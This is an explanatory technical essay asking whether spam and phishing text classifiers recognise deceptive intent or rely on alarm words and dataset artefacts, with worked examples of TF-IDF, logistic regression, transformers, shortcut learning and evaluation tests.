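# Do spam and phishing classifiers detect deceptive intent or surface vocabulary?

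## How a text detector turns an email into a verdict

Spam filters and phishing detectors sort email into messages to deliver and messages to block or mark. Commercial products use many kinds of evidence, including the sender's address, the route a message took, its links and its attachments. Many researchers study text classifiers, which label an email using only the words of its subject line and body. They train these classifiers on public collections of email and often report accuracies above 98%, but they disagree about what such a score shows. A classifier could reach it by recognising dishonest requests, words that phishing emails tend to contain, or traces of the archive that each email came from.

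### Spam, phishing and intent

*Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) defines spam as information crafted for delivery to a large number of people in spite of their wishes, so an honest advertisement for a real product can qualify. Phishing requires deception. *SOK* (Das, Baki and colleagues, 2019), a survey of phishing research, describes an attacker who impersonates a trusted entity to steal sensitive information such as account credentials or credit card numbers, while the worst harm it attributes to spam is lost time and productivity. *MeAJOR Corpus* (Mendes, Maia and Praça, 2025) nevertheless classes phishing as a type of spam and notes that researchers commonly use spam collections to study phishing detection. This is a problem because a filter can catch a great deal of spam from the names of pills and mortgage offers, which have little to do with impersonation.

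Legitimate mail, which many papers call ham or benign mail, is email that is neither spam nor phishing. Deceptive intent is the sender's aim of getting a recipient to give up credentials, money or access under false pretences. A text classifier has only the text as input, and a sentence such as "Please verify your account" can come from a thief or a bank.

Alarm words are words and phrases that people commonly associate with phishing, such as those about urgency, threats, payment or account trouble. They are at most weak evidence of phishing. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) built a set of matched honest and fraudulent workplace emails, and put urgent language into some of the honest ones because real offices use it too.

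### Counting words

The simpler of the two main kinds of detector treats an email as a bag of words. It records which words occur and how often, and discards their order. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, is the usual way to turn those counts into numbers. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, give it in this form:

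TF-IDF = log(1 + count) × log(N / number of emails containing the word)

Here "count" is the number of times the word occurs in the email, and N is the number of emails in the training collection. If N is 10,000 and an email uses a word twice, the first factor, using natural logarithms, is log 3, or about 1.10. If 100 of the 10,000 emails contain the word, the second factor is log 100, or about 4.61, and the word scores about 5.06. If 5,000 emails contain it, the second factor falls to log 2 and the score to about 0.76. Repetition matters much less than rarity, since using the word ten times instead of twice raises the first factor only from 1.10 to 2.40.

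The formula takes no account of phishing, so a surname and a threat get the same score if they are equally rare. A second component, usually a linear model, learns from labelled emails how much each word should count for or against a phishing verdict. A TF-IDF detector combines the two. The detector in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (Ahmed and Pourmoafi, 2026) has a vocabulary of 20,000 words and two-word phrases, while Kulal and colleagues keep only 100 terms, including some three-word phrases. Phrases preserve a little word order ("your account" is a different feature from "account your"), but only across neighbouring words.

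The linear model in both studies is logistic regression. It multiplies each word's value x by a learned weight w, adds the products to a constant called the bias, b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The detector flags an email whose score reaches a threshold, typically 0.5. The weights are easy to interpret. *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications* (Hamid, Jha and Rahimi, 2026) explains that each weight is a contribution in log-odds, so a word with weight 1.5 multiplies the odds of a phishing verdict by e^1.5, or about 4.5, whatever else the email contains. This limits the method, because the word "urgent" adds the same amount to the log-odds in a threat, a joke or a warning about phishing.

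### Five words and four emails

Suppose a toy detector has a vocabulary of five words, counts each word that is present as 1 instead of using TF-IDF values, and has a bias of −2. Its weights are +1.5 for "urgent", +1.2 for "verify", +0.8 for "account", −1.0 for "meeting" and −0.9 for "thanks". These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

A fraudulent email reads, "Urgent: verify your account on this page." All three alarm words are present, so z = −2 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 1.5, and the score is 0.82. The detector correctly flags the email.

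The sender now tries a rewrite, meaning a new wording of the same request: "Please confirm your sign-in details on this page by tonight." The rewrite contains none of the five words, so z equals the bias, −2, and the score drops to 0.12.

The sender could also leave the original sentence unchanged and add "Thanks, and see you at the meeting." The two harmless words lower z to 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.9 = −0.4, which gives a score of 0.40. The email gets through even though it still contains every alarm word.

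Finally, a bank writes to a customer about a real problem: "Urgent: a payment is on hold. Open the app to verify your account." The three alarm words add up to the same sum as in the fraudulent email, so the detector gives this honest message the same score, 0.82, and flags it.

| Email | z | Score | Verdict at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with three alarm words | 1.5 | 0.82 | Flagged, correctly |
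| Same request without the alarm words | −2.0 | 0.12 | Missed |
| Fraud with "meeting" and "thanks" added | −0.4 | 0.40 | Missed |
| Bank notice with three alarm words | 1.5 | 0.82 | False alarm |

Changing the threshold would not fix the model. A threshold of 0.35 would catch the fraud with the two added words, but one low enough to catch the rewrite (0.12) would also flag every email that contains none of the five words, since they all score 0.12. The original fraud and the bank notice have identical scores, so no threshold can separate them. A real detector has thousands of features, and a rewrite that avoids three of them will usually leave others in place. How much protection those others give has to be tested.

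Such errors are summarised by recall, which is the share of phishing emails that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate emails that it flags. At a threshold of 0.5, the toy model has a recall of one in three and a false-positive rate of 100% on its single legitimate email. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate.

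The share of alarms that are real also depends on how much of the mail is phishing. Das and colleagues give the example of a detector that is 90% accurate on mail in which one message in ten is an attack. Only half of its alarms are real. Attacks can be far rarer in real inboxes. If one email in a thousand is phishing, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would produce about ten false alarms for each real one. By comparison, 52% of Ahmed and Pourmoafi's training data is labeled as phishing.

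### How a transformer detector differs

A transformer detector starts from a language model, such as BERT or its smaller version DistilBERT, already trained on a large body of general text. Researchers then adapt that model to email.

A tokeniser first cuts the email into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. Common words stay whole, but rare or misspelled words break into subword tokens, so "verifcation" might become "ver", "if" and "cation". A transformer can still use these pieces, whereas a TF-IDF detector ignores the misspelled word if it wasn't in the training data.

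Each token then becomes a vector, which in DistilBERT is a list of 768 numbers. At the outset the vector depends only on the token and its position. Six layers of computation then revise the vectors, and the important operation in each is attention, which mixes information between tokens. For a token i, the layer computes how much weight to give each token j:

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

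Learned transformations produce the vectors q and k from the tokens' current vectors, d is the length of q and k, and the weights for each token add up to 1. The layer then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, v, over all the tokens, and the result feeds into the new vector for token i. After several rounds, the vector for "account" in "verify your account or lose access" differs from the one in "we were late on account of the rain", whereas a TF-IDF detector gives "account" the same weight in both. With a transformer, a "not" three words earlier, or who asks whom for what, can in principle change the numbers that determine the verdict.

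This first training teaches the model about language in general, without any phishing labels. To make it detect phishing, researchers add a small classification layer, which converts the vector of a marker at the start of the email into a score. They then fine-tune the whole network on labelled emails. The program scores a batch, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Ahmed and Pourmoafi fine-tuned DistilBERT on 50,000 emails in batches of 16, passing through the data twice. Their TF-IDF detector took under 90 seconds to train. Both detectors scored above 98% on held-out mail, within half a percentage point of each other.

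A word count covers the whole message, but transformers of this type have a length limit. BERT and DistilBERT accept at most 512 tokens, a few hundred English words, and the rest is usually cut off. A request at the bottom of a long forwarded thread may therefore never reach the model.

### Having context and using it

A transformer can combine words in ways that a word count cannot, but nothing in fine-tuning obliges it to. The error that training reduces is usually the cross-entropy, which for one email is

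−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for phishing and 0 for legitimate mail, and p is the score. The formula contains the label and the score and makes no mention of reasons. Suppose a handful of words is enough to push a phishing email's score from 0.5 to 0.99. The error on that email falls from 0.69 to 0.01, and further training has almost nothing left to correct, even if the model has made no use of what the email asks for. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, make the general point that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

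Geirhos and colleagues define a "shortcut" as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Only some possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also work on new examples from the same source. A shortcut does both, and fails only when the new data differ systematically from the old, whereas the intended solution continues to work. A test on held-out examples from the same source therefore cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution, however large the test is.

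In one language task, a model has to find the correct line of argument. BERT had access to every word of the argument, but it scored above chance because the presence of the word "not" was a usable clue to the answer in that dataset. When researchers removed such superficial correlations from the data, its performance fell to chance.

The problem persists in larger models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, studied natural language inference, where a system gets two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They deleted every noun from the test items and measured how much of its above-chance performance each system kept. On MNLI, an old, popular benchmark, a fine-tuned RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) kept 72%. On ANLI, which its makers designed to defeat easy cues, a larger RoBERTa kept 24%. The large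 language models that answered without a reasoning step showed the same gap.

One possible explanation was that the models had memorised MNLI, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected 368 new items that no model could have seen. With the nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on new items in MNLI's style than on items without its typical cues. With the nouns in place, they got at least 93% of the cue-free items right, so they could draw the inference when they had to. When a cue and an inference give the same answer, a benchmark score can't show which one a model used. This point applies to email more safely than any of the percentages do, because the study contains no phishing data.

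The corresponding risk in email is a lexical shortcut, a word-based decision rule that predicts the label in the training data but fails when an email's wording doesn't reflect its intent. The five-word model is entirely a lexical shortcut. Whether a fine-tuned transformer also relies on shortcuts has to be tested, and the ones it could learn depend on its training emails.

### The public collections

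Six collections recur in this literature. Hamid and colleagues merged all six, as did Ahmed and Pourmoafi. The table uses the sizes that Mendes and colleagues list; other papers give different sizes, depending on the version of the collection and how it was cleaned.

| Collection | Source | Period | Classes | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Mailboxes of about 150 employees of one US energy company | 1997–2002 | Legitimate; the version in the merged set adds spam | 517,401 |
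| Ling-Spam | A mailing list for linguists, plus spam | Up to about 2000 | Legitimate and spam | 2,893 |
| SpamAssassin | Mostly one developer's own mail | Around 2002 | Legitimate and spam | 6,047 |
| CEAS 2008 | A spam-filter competition | 2008 | Legitimate and spam, some of it phishing | 39,154 |
| Nazario | One researcher's inbox | 2004 to the 2020s | Phishing only | 11,527 |
| Nigerian Fraud | Advance-fee fraud letters | 1998–2007 | Fraud only | 3,975 |

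Privacy explains much of this odd assortment. The maker of the SpamAssassin corpus announced it in October 2002 in *fully-public corpus of mail available*, a post to the Spambayes mailing list. He pointed out that building a public corpus typically means giving away one's own mail, which the people who wrote it may not welcome. He did so anyway but left out messages that weren't already public, which probably tilts the collection towards mailing lists and newsletters. The organisers of the CEAS competition also needed legitimate mail, and jmason.ie's *CEAS needs your ham* (2008) passed on their appeal for donations of non-sensitive messages, including automatic notifications.

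The fraudulent emails are an equally narrow sample. According to *Phishing Codebook* (2024), Jose Nazario hand-screened the phishing emails that arrived in his personal inbox, which may not resemble what other people receive. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) describes the Nigerian Fraud letters as mostly offering large sums of money or asking for personal information. These letters are deceptive, but one from a supposed heir has little in common with a fake login notice.

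Nazario and Nigerian Fraud are the only two of the six collections that consist entirely of fraud, and they are small. After Hamid and colleagues cleaned the merged data and removed duplicates across sources, these two collections supplied 4,752 of the 74,232 emails, or about 6%. The other four supply most of the malicious class, which Hamid and colleagues describe as largely spam and advance-fee fraud. Ahmed and Pourmoafi label that whole class "phishing". Recall on such data therefore depends in large part on how much of the spam a classifier catches.

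The legitimate and malicious emails also come from different people, workplaces and years, so the two classes differ in ways that have nothing to do with deception. A dataset artefact is a pattern that results from how someone assembled a dataset, not from the difference between phishing and legitimate mail. A corpus marker is a dataset artefact in the text that reveals which collection an email came from, such as a company name, a date or a mailing list footer. In *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP* (2026), for example, "enron", "vince" and "houston" were strong signs of legitimate mail. A random split leaves such markers in both the training and test data, which raises the detector's score. A cross-corpus test, which trains a detector on one collection and tests it on another, removes this advantage unless both collections share the marker.

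## Four views of what the detectors have learned

Researchers have proposed at least four accounts of what a detector has learned, sometimes only in a sentence or two of a paper about something else. All four are consistent with a score above 98% on a random split of these collections. In each account, a text classifier does something other than recognise deceptive intent itself. The accounts differ on what it does and whether that is a fault.

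### Alarm words

On the first view, the detector has learned to associate alarming language with phishing. Phishing emails have long relied on threats, deadlines and money, so alarming words distinguish them well from legitimate emails in old collections, and a classifier trained only to label emails correctly will give those words heavy weights. If that is right, an attacker who makes the same request without the alarming words should get more emails past the detector.

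Liu and Stirewalt draw this conclusion most directly in *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*. When they had a language model rewrite phishing emails as polished professional messages, the share that their detector caught fell from 99.7% to 88%. They say this suggests that phishing classifiers "rely heavily on lexical phishing indicators". *Next-Generation Phishing* identifies some of those indicators. In a sample of 200 emails, terms such as "royal family", "urgent" and "large payment" largely determined the boundary between the classes. Recall fell when the researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite the emails to ask for the same information while avoiding urgency, deadlines, generic greetings and sums of money.

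The fall in recall is weak evidence that the detector relied on alarm words. Rewriting an email changes nearly everything in it, including the greeting, spelling, sentence length and tone, and any of these could have helped the detector before. Liu and Stirewalt report no rewritten legitimate emails for comparison. Their detector still caught 88% of the rewrites, so it must have been using something that the rewriting didn't remove. The results show that wording matters, but it is much less clear which wording.

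### Traces of the collections

On the second view, detectors also depend on surface wording, but many of the words they rely on are corpus markers, which a random split leaves in both the training and the test data. A detector could therefore score almost perfectly without learning anything useful for mail outside the six collections.

Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, supply the main evidence. Simple linear models correctly identified which of the six collections an email came from about 97% of the time. When Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan inspected and masked the words that their phishing detectors used, they found that the detectors relied "partly" on corpus markers, dates and similar traces. They conclude that benchmark accuracy alone is insufficient for judging robustness, which is a much weaker claim than that it measures only artefacts.

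In a related experiment, reported in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025), Pajola and colleagues generated a synthetic collection of phishing and legitimate emails from invented user profiles. Classical models trained on older collections lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on the new one. The artefact view predicts such a loss, though an unfamiliar writing style could also cause it. Pajola and colleagues also note that some of the old datasets don't annotate what the attacker was after, so detectors trained on them get a label for each email but no information about the request that justified the label.

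Both views can be partly true of the same detector, but they have different practical consequences, because a weight on "urgent" may still help somewhat in a new mailbox and a weight on "enron" will not.

### Sound ranking, misplaced thresholds

A detector's score ranks emails from least to most suspicious and, together with a threshold, separates mail to deliver from mail to flag. The ranking can be good even when the threshold separates the mail badly.

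Suppose that legitimate emails in an old collection score between 0.02 and 0.10 and phishing emails between 0.60 and 0.95. An administrator sets the threshold just above 0.10. At a new workplace the legitimate mail looks unfamiliar to the detector and scores between 0.15 and 0.40, while the phishing scores as before. Every phishing email still outranks every legitimate one, and a threshold of 0.5 would separate them perfectly, but the old threshold flags the entire mailbox. (These numbers are invented.)

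Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *CyberCane*, argue that something like this happens to real detectors. They trained detectors on older mail and tested them on DataPhish 2025, a recent collection of emails written by humans and language models. A TF-IDF detector reached an AUROC of 0.977, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen phishing email scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. A similar model that used embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents a text, reached 0.984. Yet thresholds meant to flag 1% of legitimate mail flagged more than 20% of it. When they kept the source of the legitimate mail fixed and switched only the phishing from human-written to model-written, the trained detectors' recall held up. They therefore blame the change in legitimate mail, which they say differs from one organisation to the next, whereas a single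 phishing campaign reaches many organisations.

Hakim and colleagues do not claim that the detectors understand intent, and their results can be explained without assuming so. The TF-IDF detector uses almost no information about word order, yet it ranks nearly as well as the one with embeddings.

The detectors rank new mail well overall, but less well at the strict settings that a real filter needs. Hakim and colleagues calculated how the detectors would do with ideal thresholds, chosen using the new mail's labels so that exactly 1% of the legitimate emails were flagged. The TF-IDF detector caught 67.8% of the phishing emails and the embedding detector 65.7%, so about a third of the phishing ranked below the most suspicious 1% of legitimate mail. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, most of which would produce far too many false alarms for a working mailbox. Misplaced thresholds account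 for much of the failure on new mail, but at strict settings some of it comes from the ranking itself.

### What the text leaves open

The fourth view is that words are legitimate but partial evidence of phishing, because the text of an email often doesn't show what its sender intends. *Learning to Detect Phishing Emails* (Fette, Sadeh and Tomasic, 2007) presents an early form of this view. It argues that filters that look only at the text often miss phishing emails because phishers try to imitate emails that a real company would send or has already sent. The paper's own detector, PILFER, used ten features, most of them unrelated to the email's wording. It checked, for example, whether a link pointed to a domain less than 60 days old, and whether a link that displayed "paypal.com" actually led somewhere else. Words still contributed through one feature, the verdict of the SpamAssassin filter,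 which does analyze the text. On about 860 phishing emails and 6,950 legitimate ones, PILFER caught over 96% of the phishing and misclassified about 0.1% of the legitimate mail.

Some critics of text filters argue from experience and don't claim that such filters must fail. A stronger argument is that a deceptive message can have exactly the same visible text as an honest one. Suppose a bank sends its customers the message "Your statement is ready. Sign in to view it." A thief copies the message and changes only the address behind "Sign in". A detector that reads only the visible text receives the same input in both cases, so it must give both messages the same score. A larger model or more training data wouldn't change this.

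The best that a text-only model can do is to estimate how often emails with that text are phishing:

P(phishing | text) = F / (F + L)

Here F is the number of fraudulent emails with that text and L is the number of legitimate ones. If the bank sends 9,000 copies and the thief sends 1,000, the right score is 0.10, because the text alone can only show how likely an email with that wording is to be fraudulent. Delivering all of them would let 1,000 frauds through, and blocking all of them would lose 9,000 genuine notices.

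The correct score also depends on whose mail it is. At a company where nobody has an account with that bank, L is close to zero and the same sentence should score close to 1. Even a perfect text model would need new estimates when the surrounding legitimate mail changed, which is one reason to expect the threshold failures that Hakim and colleagues found.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.9 million distinct phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. Of these, 73% asked the recipient to follow a link, so the harm lay at a destination that the prose need not reveal. About 5% carried a PDF, typically with a short message in the email and the false story in the attachment. Among invoice-themed phishing emails from 2025, nearly 47% asked the victim to make contact offline, for instance by phone. The decisive evidence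 in such an email may be a phone number, which doesn't help a classifier that doesn't know whose number it is.

The argument implies a limit on what a detector can learn from text alone, but it does not establish where that limit is. Nobody honest sends a letter offering a share of a dead general's fortune, and few honest senders write "Reply with your password," so the text of such emails is nearly enough to identify them as deceptive. The fourth view therefore does not excuse a detector that misses a request for a password once the word "urgent" is removed.

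### When a word counts as evidence

Reliance on alarm words is a defect in the first view and reasonable within limits in the fourth. Language model researchers have had much the same argument in general terms.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strict position. In a task that requires understanding language, they argue, no single word should carry any information about the label by itself. With two equally common labels, that means

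P(label | word) = 0.5 for every word.

Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually accompanies praise, but a competent reader knows it can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence and wouldn't judge the review by that word alone. On this account, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

Gardner and colleagues also show how selective collection creates such correlations. Adapted to email, their model starts with a word that is equally common in phishing and legitimate mail. Whoever assembles the dataset discards a legitimate email containing that word with probability r. Among the remaining emails with the word, the share that is phishing is

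1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0 the share stays at 0.5. With r = 0.8 it rises to 0.83, and collecting more emails in the same way doesn't change it. The model fits the public collections well. The SpamAssassin corpus leaves out messages that weren't already public, and a bank's notice to a customer is private. If such omissions removed four in five honest emails that say "verify your account", the phrase would be strong evidence of phishing in the dataset even if it were no evidence of it in the original mail.

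They concede that a word like "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants accurate classifications, but say it becomes a red herring when the aim is to show that a machine understands language. Accurate classification is enough for a mail administrator, but anyone who cites a benchmark score as proof that a detector recognises fraud needs to show understanding.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that almost everything fails the strict criterion. Using a toy grammar, he shows that all the words are uninformative only if several proportions balance exactly, such as those of negated and plain sentences, which will almost never happen in real language. He finds it more useful to ask whether changing a word would change the label. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment alone, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses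 it. Both original words may correlate with praise, and counts can't be used to distinguish the two correlations, but the only one he wants to remove as an artefact is the one with "pizza". He concludes that a useful definition of spurious correlation requires some knowledge of the subject.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) refines the idea by separating necessity from sufficiency. A word is necessary to the extent that replacing it would change the label, and sufficient to the extent that inserting it would produce the label. A film director's name is neither. The word "not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, so a good model should depend on it while also taking the rest of the sentence into account.

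Words in an email can be sorted by whether they are necessary or sufficient for a fraudulent request. "Enron" is neither. In "Reply with your password", the word "password" is necessary, since asking for a T-shirt size instead would be harmless, but it isn't sufficient, because it also appears in "Never tell anyone your password." "Urgent" is harder to classify. Like "enron", it isn't necessary, since deleting it leaves the fraudulent request intact, but its presence isn't an accident of data collection, because fraudsters use it to hurry people.

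Eisenstein points out that a writer may have the label in mind before writing, in which case the label causes the text rather than the reverse. In phishing, the intent to deceive comes first, and an alarm word is a sign of it. The word can be good evidence of that intent but is unreliable when the attacker can easily leave it out.

### A test with two halves

If intent precedes the text, editing a stored email can't change what its sender wanted. It can change what the email asks for, so a workable test has to be about the request. To count as tracking intent, a detector should give the same verdict when the wording changes but the request doesn't, and a different verdict when the request changes from fraudulent to harmless, or the reverse, but the wording hardly changes. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls these invariance tests and sensitivity tests. A detector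 has to pass both, since one that flags every email would have perfect invariance.

The five-word detector fails the invariance test because it missed the fraud once the sender had reworded it. It also fails the sensitivity test, because it would flag a security officer's warning such as "Urgent: never verify your account on this page", which still contains all three alarm words. Park and colleagues raise a similar objection to topic models based on word counts, which they say treat "I give you money" and "you give me money" as equivalent, even though who gives what to whom is central to phishing.

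Contrast sets are a well-developed method for testing the sensitivity half. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test examples from ten datasets, usually changing the correct label while keeping the incidental cues. Models did markedly worse on the edited examples than on the originals, by up to 25% in some cases. The strictest measure, contrast consistency, gives a model credit only if it gets every example in a set right. An email version could group a fraudulent email with a reworded fraud and a harmless near-copy. A detector that got each one right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all three right only 73% of the time.

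Gardner and colleagues distinguish contrast sets from adversarial examples, which change a model's verdict while the correct label stays the same. Rewritten phishing emails are still phishing, so they belong with the adversarial examples. Even catching all of them would show only that rewording doesn't change a detector's verdict.

The way researchers make the edits also affects the result. Joshi and colleagues tested one RoBERTa model on two sets of sentence pairs that should both have exposed the same shortcut, relying on words shared by the sentences in a pair. On the cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, the model scored 56.2% on one set and 93.6% on the other. The harder set contained constructions that were rare in the training data, so unfamiliar language may explain part of the failure. Similarly, a detector could fail on a rewritten phishing email because of the language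 model's style rather than the missing alarm words. Rewriting legitimate emails in the same way would help to separate the two explanations.

Even a perfect result would leave some doubt. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning they can reveal that a model draws the line in the wrong place but can't confirm that its placement is right. The test also applies only to requests that the text discloses. It excludes the bank's notice and the thief's copy because no text-only detector could classify them differently.

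### Alarming or neutral, fraudulent or harmless

Crossing tone with request gives four kinds of email.

| | Fraudulent request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming wording | "Urgent: reply with your password or lose your mailbox." | "Urgent: the server shuts down at five. Save your work." |
| Neutral wording | "To add storage to your mailbox, reply with your password." | "The minutes of Tuesday's meeting are below." |

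Tone and request agree in the top left and bottom right cells. If such emails make up 98% of a test set, a detector that classifies by tone alone will score 98%, and one that classifies perfectly by request will score 100%. Ordinary models often differ by that much, so telling which rule a detector has learned requires its results on the other two cells as well as its overall score. A detector that tracked requests would flag both emails in the left-hand column and deliver both in the right-hand column.

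Each view predicts something different when taken in its pure form:

| Email | Alarm words | Dataset artefacts | Ranking and thresholds | Partial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming fraud | Detector flags it | Verdict follows resemblance to a source collection | High score | High probability, since few honest emails share the text |
| Neutral fraud | Detector misses it | Same | High score, much like alarming fraud | High if honest senders rarely write this way, otherwise uncertain |
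| Alarming but harmless | Detector flags it | Same | Lower score than most fraud, but an old threshold may still flag it | Some false alarms are unavoidable |
| Neutral and harmless | Detector delivers it | Same | Low score, though an old threshold may flag it | Low, except where fraudsters copy routine notices |

The entries for harmless mail under "Ranking and thresholds" extend the argument of Hakim and colleagues, who did not base it on the tone of legitimate emails. Real detectors probably mix several of these tendencies, so the predictions are about error rates over many emails, not how a detector will classify any single one.

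Experiments can test several of the disagreements between these views. The alarm-word and artefact views disagree about which words detectors rely on most, and therefore about how much of its performance a detector should keep on mail from a source it has never seen. The alarm-word and threshold views disagree about why detectors miss frauds reworded in neutral language. If the reworded frauds rank among the honest mail, losing the alarm words has damaged the ranking. If they score below a fixed threshold but still rank above nearly all the honest mail, the threshold is the problem. Recall at a single threshold can't distinguish these outcomes.

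Comparing honest but alarming mail with calm mail from the same office helps show why a detector flags it. A detector that flags both at the same high rate has a badly placed threshold, while one that flags mainly the alarming messages is reacting to their tone. The partial-evidence view also raises the question of whether the remaining errors fall on texts that both honest and dishonest senders write. If a transformer still flags "Never reply with your password", missing information can't be the reason, because the sentence contains everything needed to classify it correctly.

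## Whether the deciding words describe phishing or identify the dataset

Researchers can test the alarm-word view against the artefact view by finding the words that produce a detector's verdicts. Several methods can find these words, and each supports a different conclusion.

### Finding the words behind a verdict

A linear TF-IDF detector's learned weights are its decision rule, so they show directly how each word affects the score. A large weight shows that a word moves the score whenever it occurs, but not why the word goes with the label or how often it occurs. A word's weight also depends on the rest of the vocabulary. If "verify" and "account" nearly always appear together, training can split the weight between them in many ways with little effect on the classifications, and both words may rank low as a result.

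A transformer has no single weight for each word, so researchers often study how its output changes when they change the input. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many copies of an email with random words deleted, runs the detector on each copy, and fits a linear model to the scores. The linear model approximates the detector's behaviour on text close to the original email. But deleting words breaks sentences, and the detector may score the copies oddly for that reason alone.

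SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A word's SHAP value is the average change in the classifier's score when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the email's words one at a time. Even a short email has too many orders to try, so programs usually estimate the average or use a formula specific to the type of model.

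These methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a detector gives a score of 1 to any email that contains "click" or "http", and 0 to everything else. If an email contains both words, deleting either one leaves the score at 1, so a test that deletes one word at a time would assign neither any importance. SHAP gives each word 0.5, because only the first of the two words added raises the score, and each is added first in half of the orders.

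For a linear model whose words occur independently, SHAP has a simple form in log-odds:

SHAP value = w × (x − average x)

Here w is the word's weight, x is its value in this email, and the average is over a set of comparison emails. Under this formula, a word can affect the verdict even when it is absent. If "enron" has a strong negative weight and is common in the comparison mail, its absence pushes an email slightly towards a phishing verdict, whether or not the email is fraudulent.

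Researchers can also delete a whole class of words at once. Masking the words in the test emails and counting the extra errors shows how much a trained detector relies on them. Removing the words before training a new detector instead tests whether other words can replace them. A detector might depend heavily on "enron" and still perform almost as well when retrained without it, because "houston" and "vince" take its place.

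None of these procedures can distinguish words that indicate fraud from words that identify an email's source archive. Someone who knows where the emails came from has to look at the words.

### The strongest words in one detector

*Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP* publishes sixteen weights from a logistic regression model, so readers can inspect some of the words that influence its classifications. The study combined three public datasets, totalling 53,973 emails, and kept a vocabulary of 5,000 words and two-word phrases. The model classified 95.41% of the held-out emails correctly. The table groups the published weights by kind of word. Positive weights count towards phishing.

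| Kind of word | Towards phishing | Towards legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm words | None | None |
| Topic words and ordinary email vocabulary | remove (5.89), info (4.56), click (4.21), med (3.98), site (3.45), medication (3.12), free (2.89) | schedule (−3.95), attach (−3.67), meeting (−3.12), project (−2.98) |
| Corpus markers, certain or possible | http (7.12) | enron (−5.42), vince (−4.87), language (−4.23), houston (−3.41) |

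No word in the first row expresses urgency, a threat, a payment or trouble with an account, which is surprising if alarm words drive such detectors. The study describes "click" as an urgency cue, but "click" is an instruction and is common in newsletters. "Remove" probably comes from the opt-out instructions in bulk advertising, and "med" and "medication" from people selling drugs. Words such as "urgent" and "suspended" may have moderate weights further down the list, and many moderate weights can add up, so this detector may still respond to alarm even though its strongest single cues are not alarm words.

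The third row needs some judgement. The study itself marks "enron", "vince" and "houston" as terms specific to the Enron collection and warns that the model may have overfitted to them. It doesn't mark "language", but many merged collections include mail from a list for linguists, and the word may come from there. "Http" is odd because the study's preprocessing was supposed to strip out web addresses. Perhaps fragments survived where stray spaces had broken an address. If so, the heaviest weight in the model partly reflects how someone formatted the files. (The study's text and its table of errors also disagree about which class is larger, though the signs of the weights make sense as printed.)

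A marker this strong can decide the verdict on an email. Suppose, for illustration, that "enron" has a TF-IDF value of 0.3 in an office email that scores 0.20, below the phishing threshold of 0.5. With the study's weight of −5.42, the word contributes −5.42 × 0.3, or about −1.63, to the log-odds of phishing. Masking it multiplies the odds by about 5.1 and raises the score to 0.56, so the detector flags the email.

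All three acknowledged markers count towards legitimate mail. Mail from a company other than Enron would therefore lack this evidence of legitimacy, while "click" and "free" would still count against it. This would produce more false alarms than missed frauds, which fits Hakim and colleagues' finding that changes in legitimate mail cause much of the trouble.

### The words that people pick

People also use vocabulary when they judge an email, so it helps to know whether they rely on the same words as classifiers. In *Evaluating Human and Machine Confidence in Phishing Email Detection*, Jain, Dhar and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of interpretable model on an Enron dataset with phishing labels. They also had ChatGPT write ten phishing and ten legitimate emails. Participants classified these twenty emails, rated their confidence and named the words that influenced them.

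"Account" makes up four of the ten entries in the models' list of important words for phishing emails, and four of the ten for legitimate ones. The other phishing entries include "desk", "bank", "support" and "revised". Participants more often named words related to the pressure or the request, such as "verify", "payment", "funds" and "link", and "hours" appears twice in their list. This suggests they noticed deadlines that the models' top words don't capture. But participants also named "payment" and "password" for legitimate emails, so they evidently didn't treat either word as proof of fraud.

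Jain and colleagues conclude that people draw on a wider variety of cues than models do, but the published lists support this only weakly. For phishing, the people's ten entries contain nine different words and the models' contain seven. For legitimate mail, the counts are seven and six.

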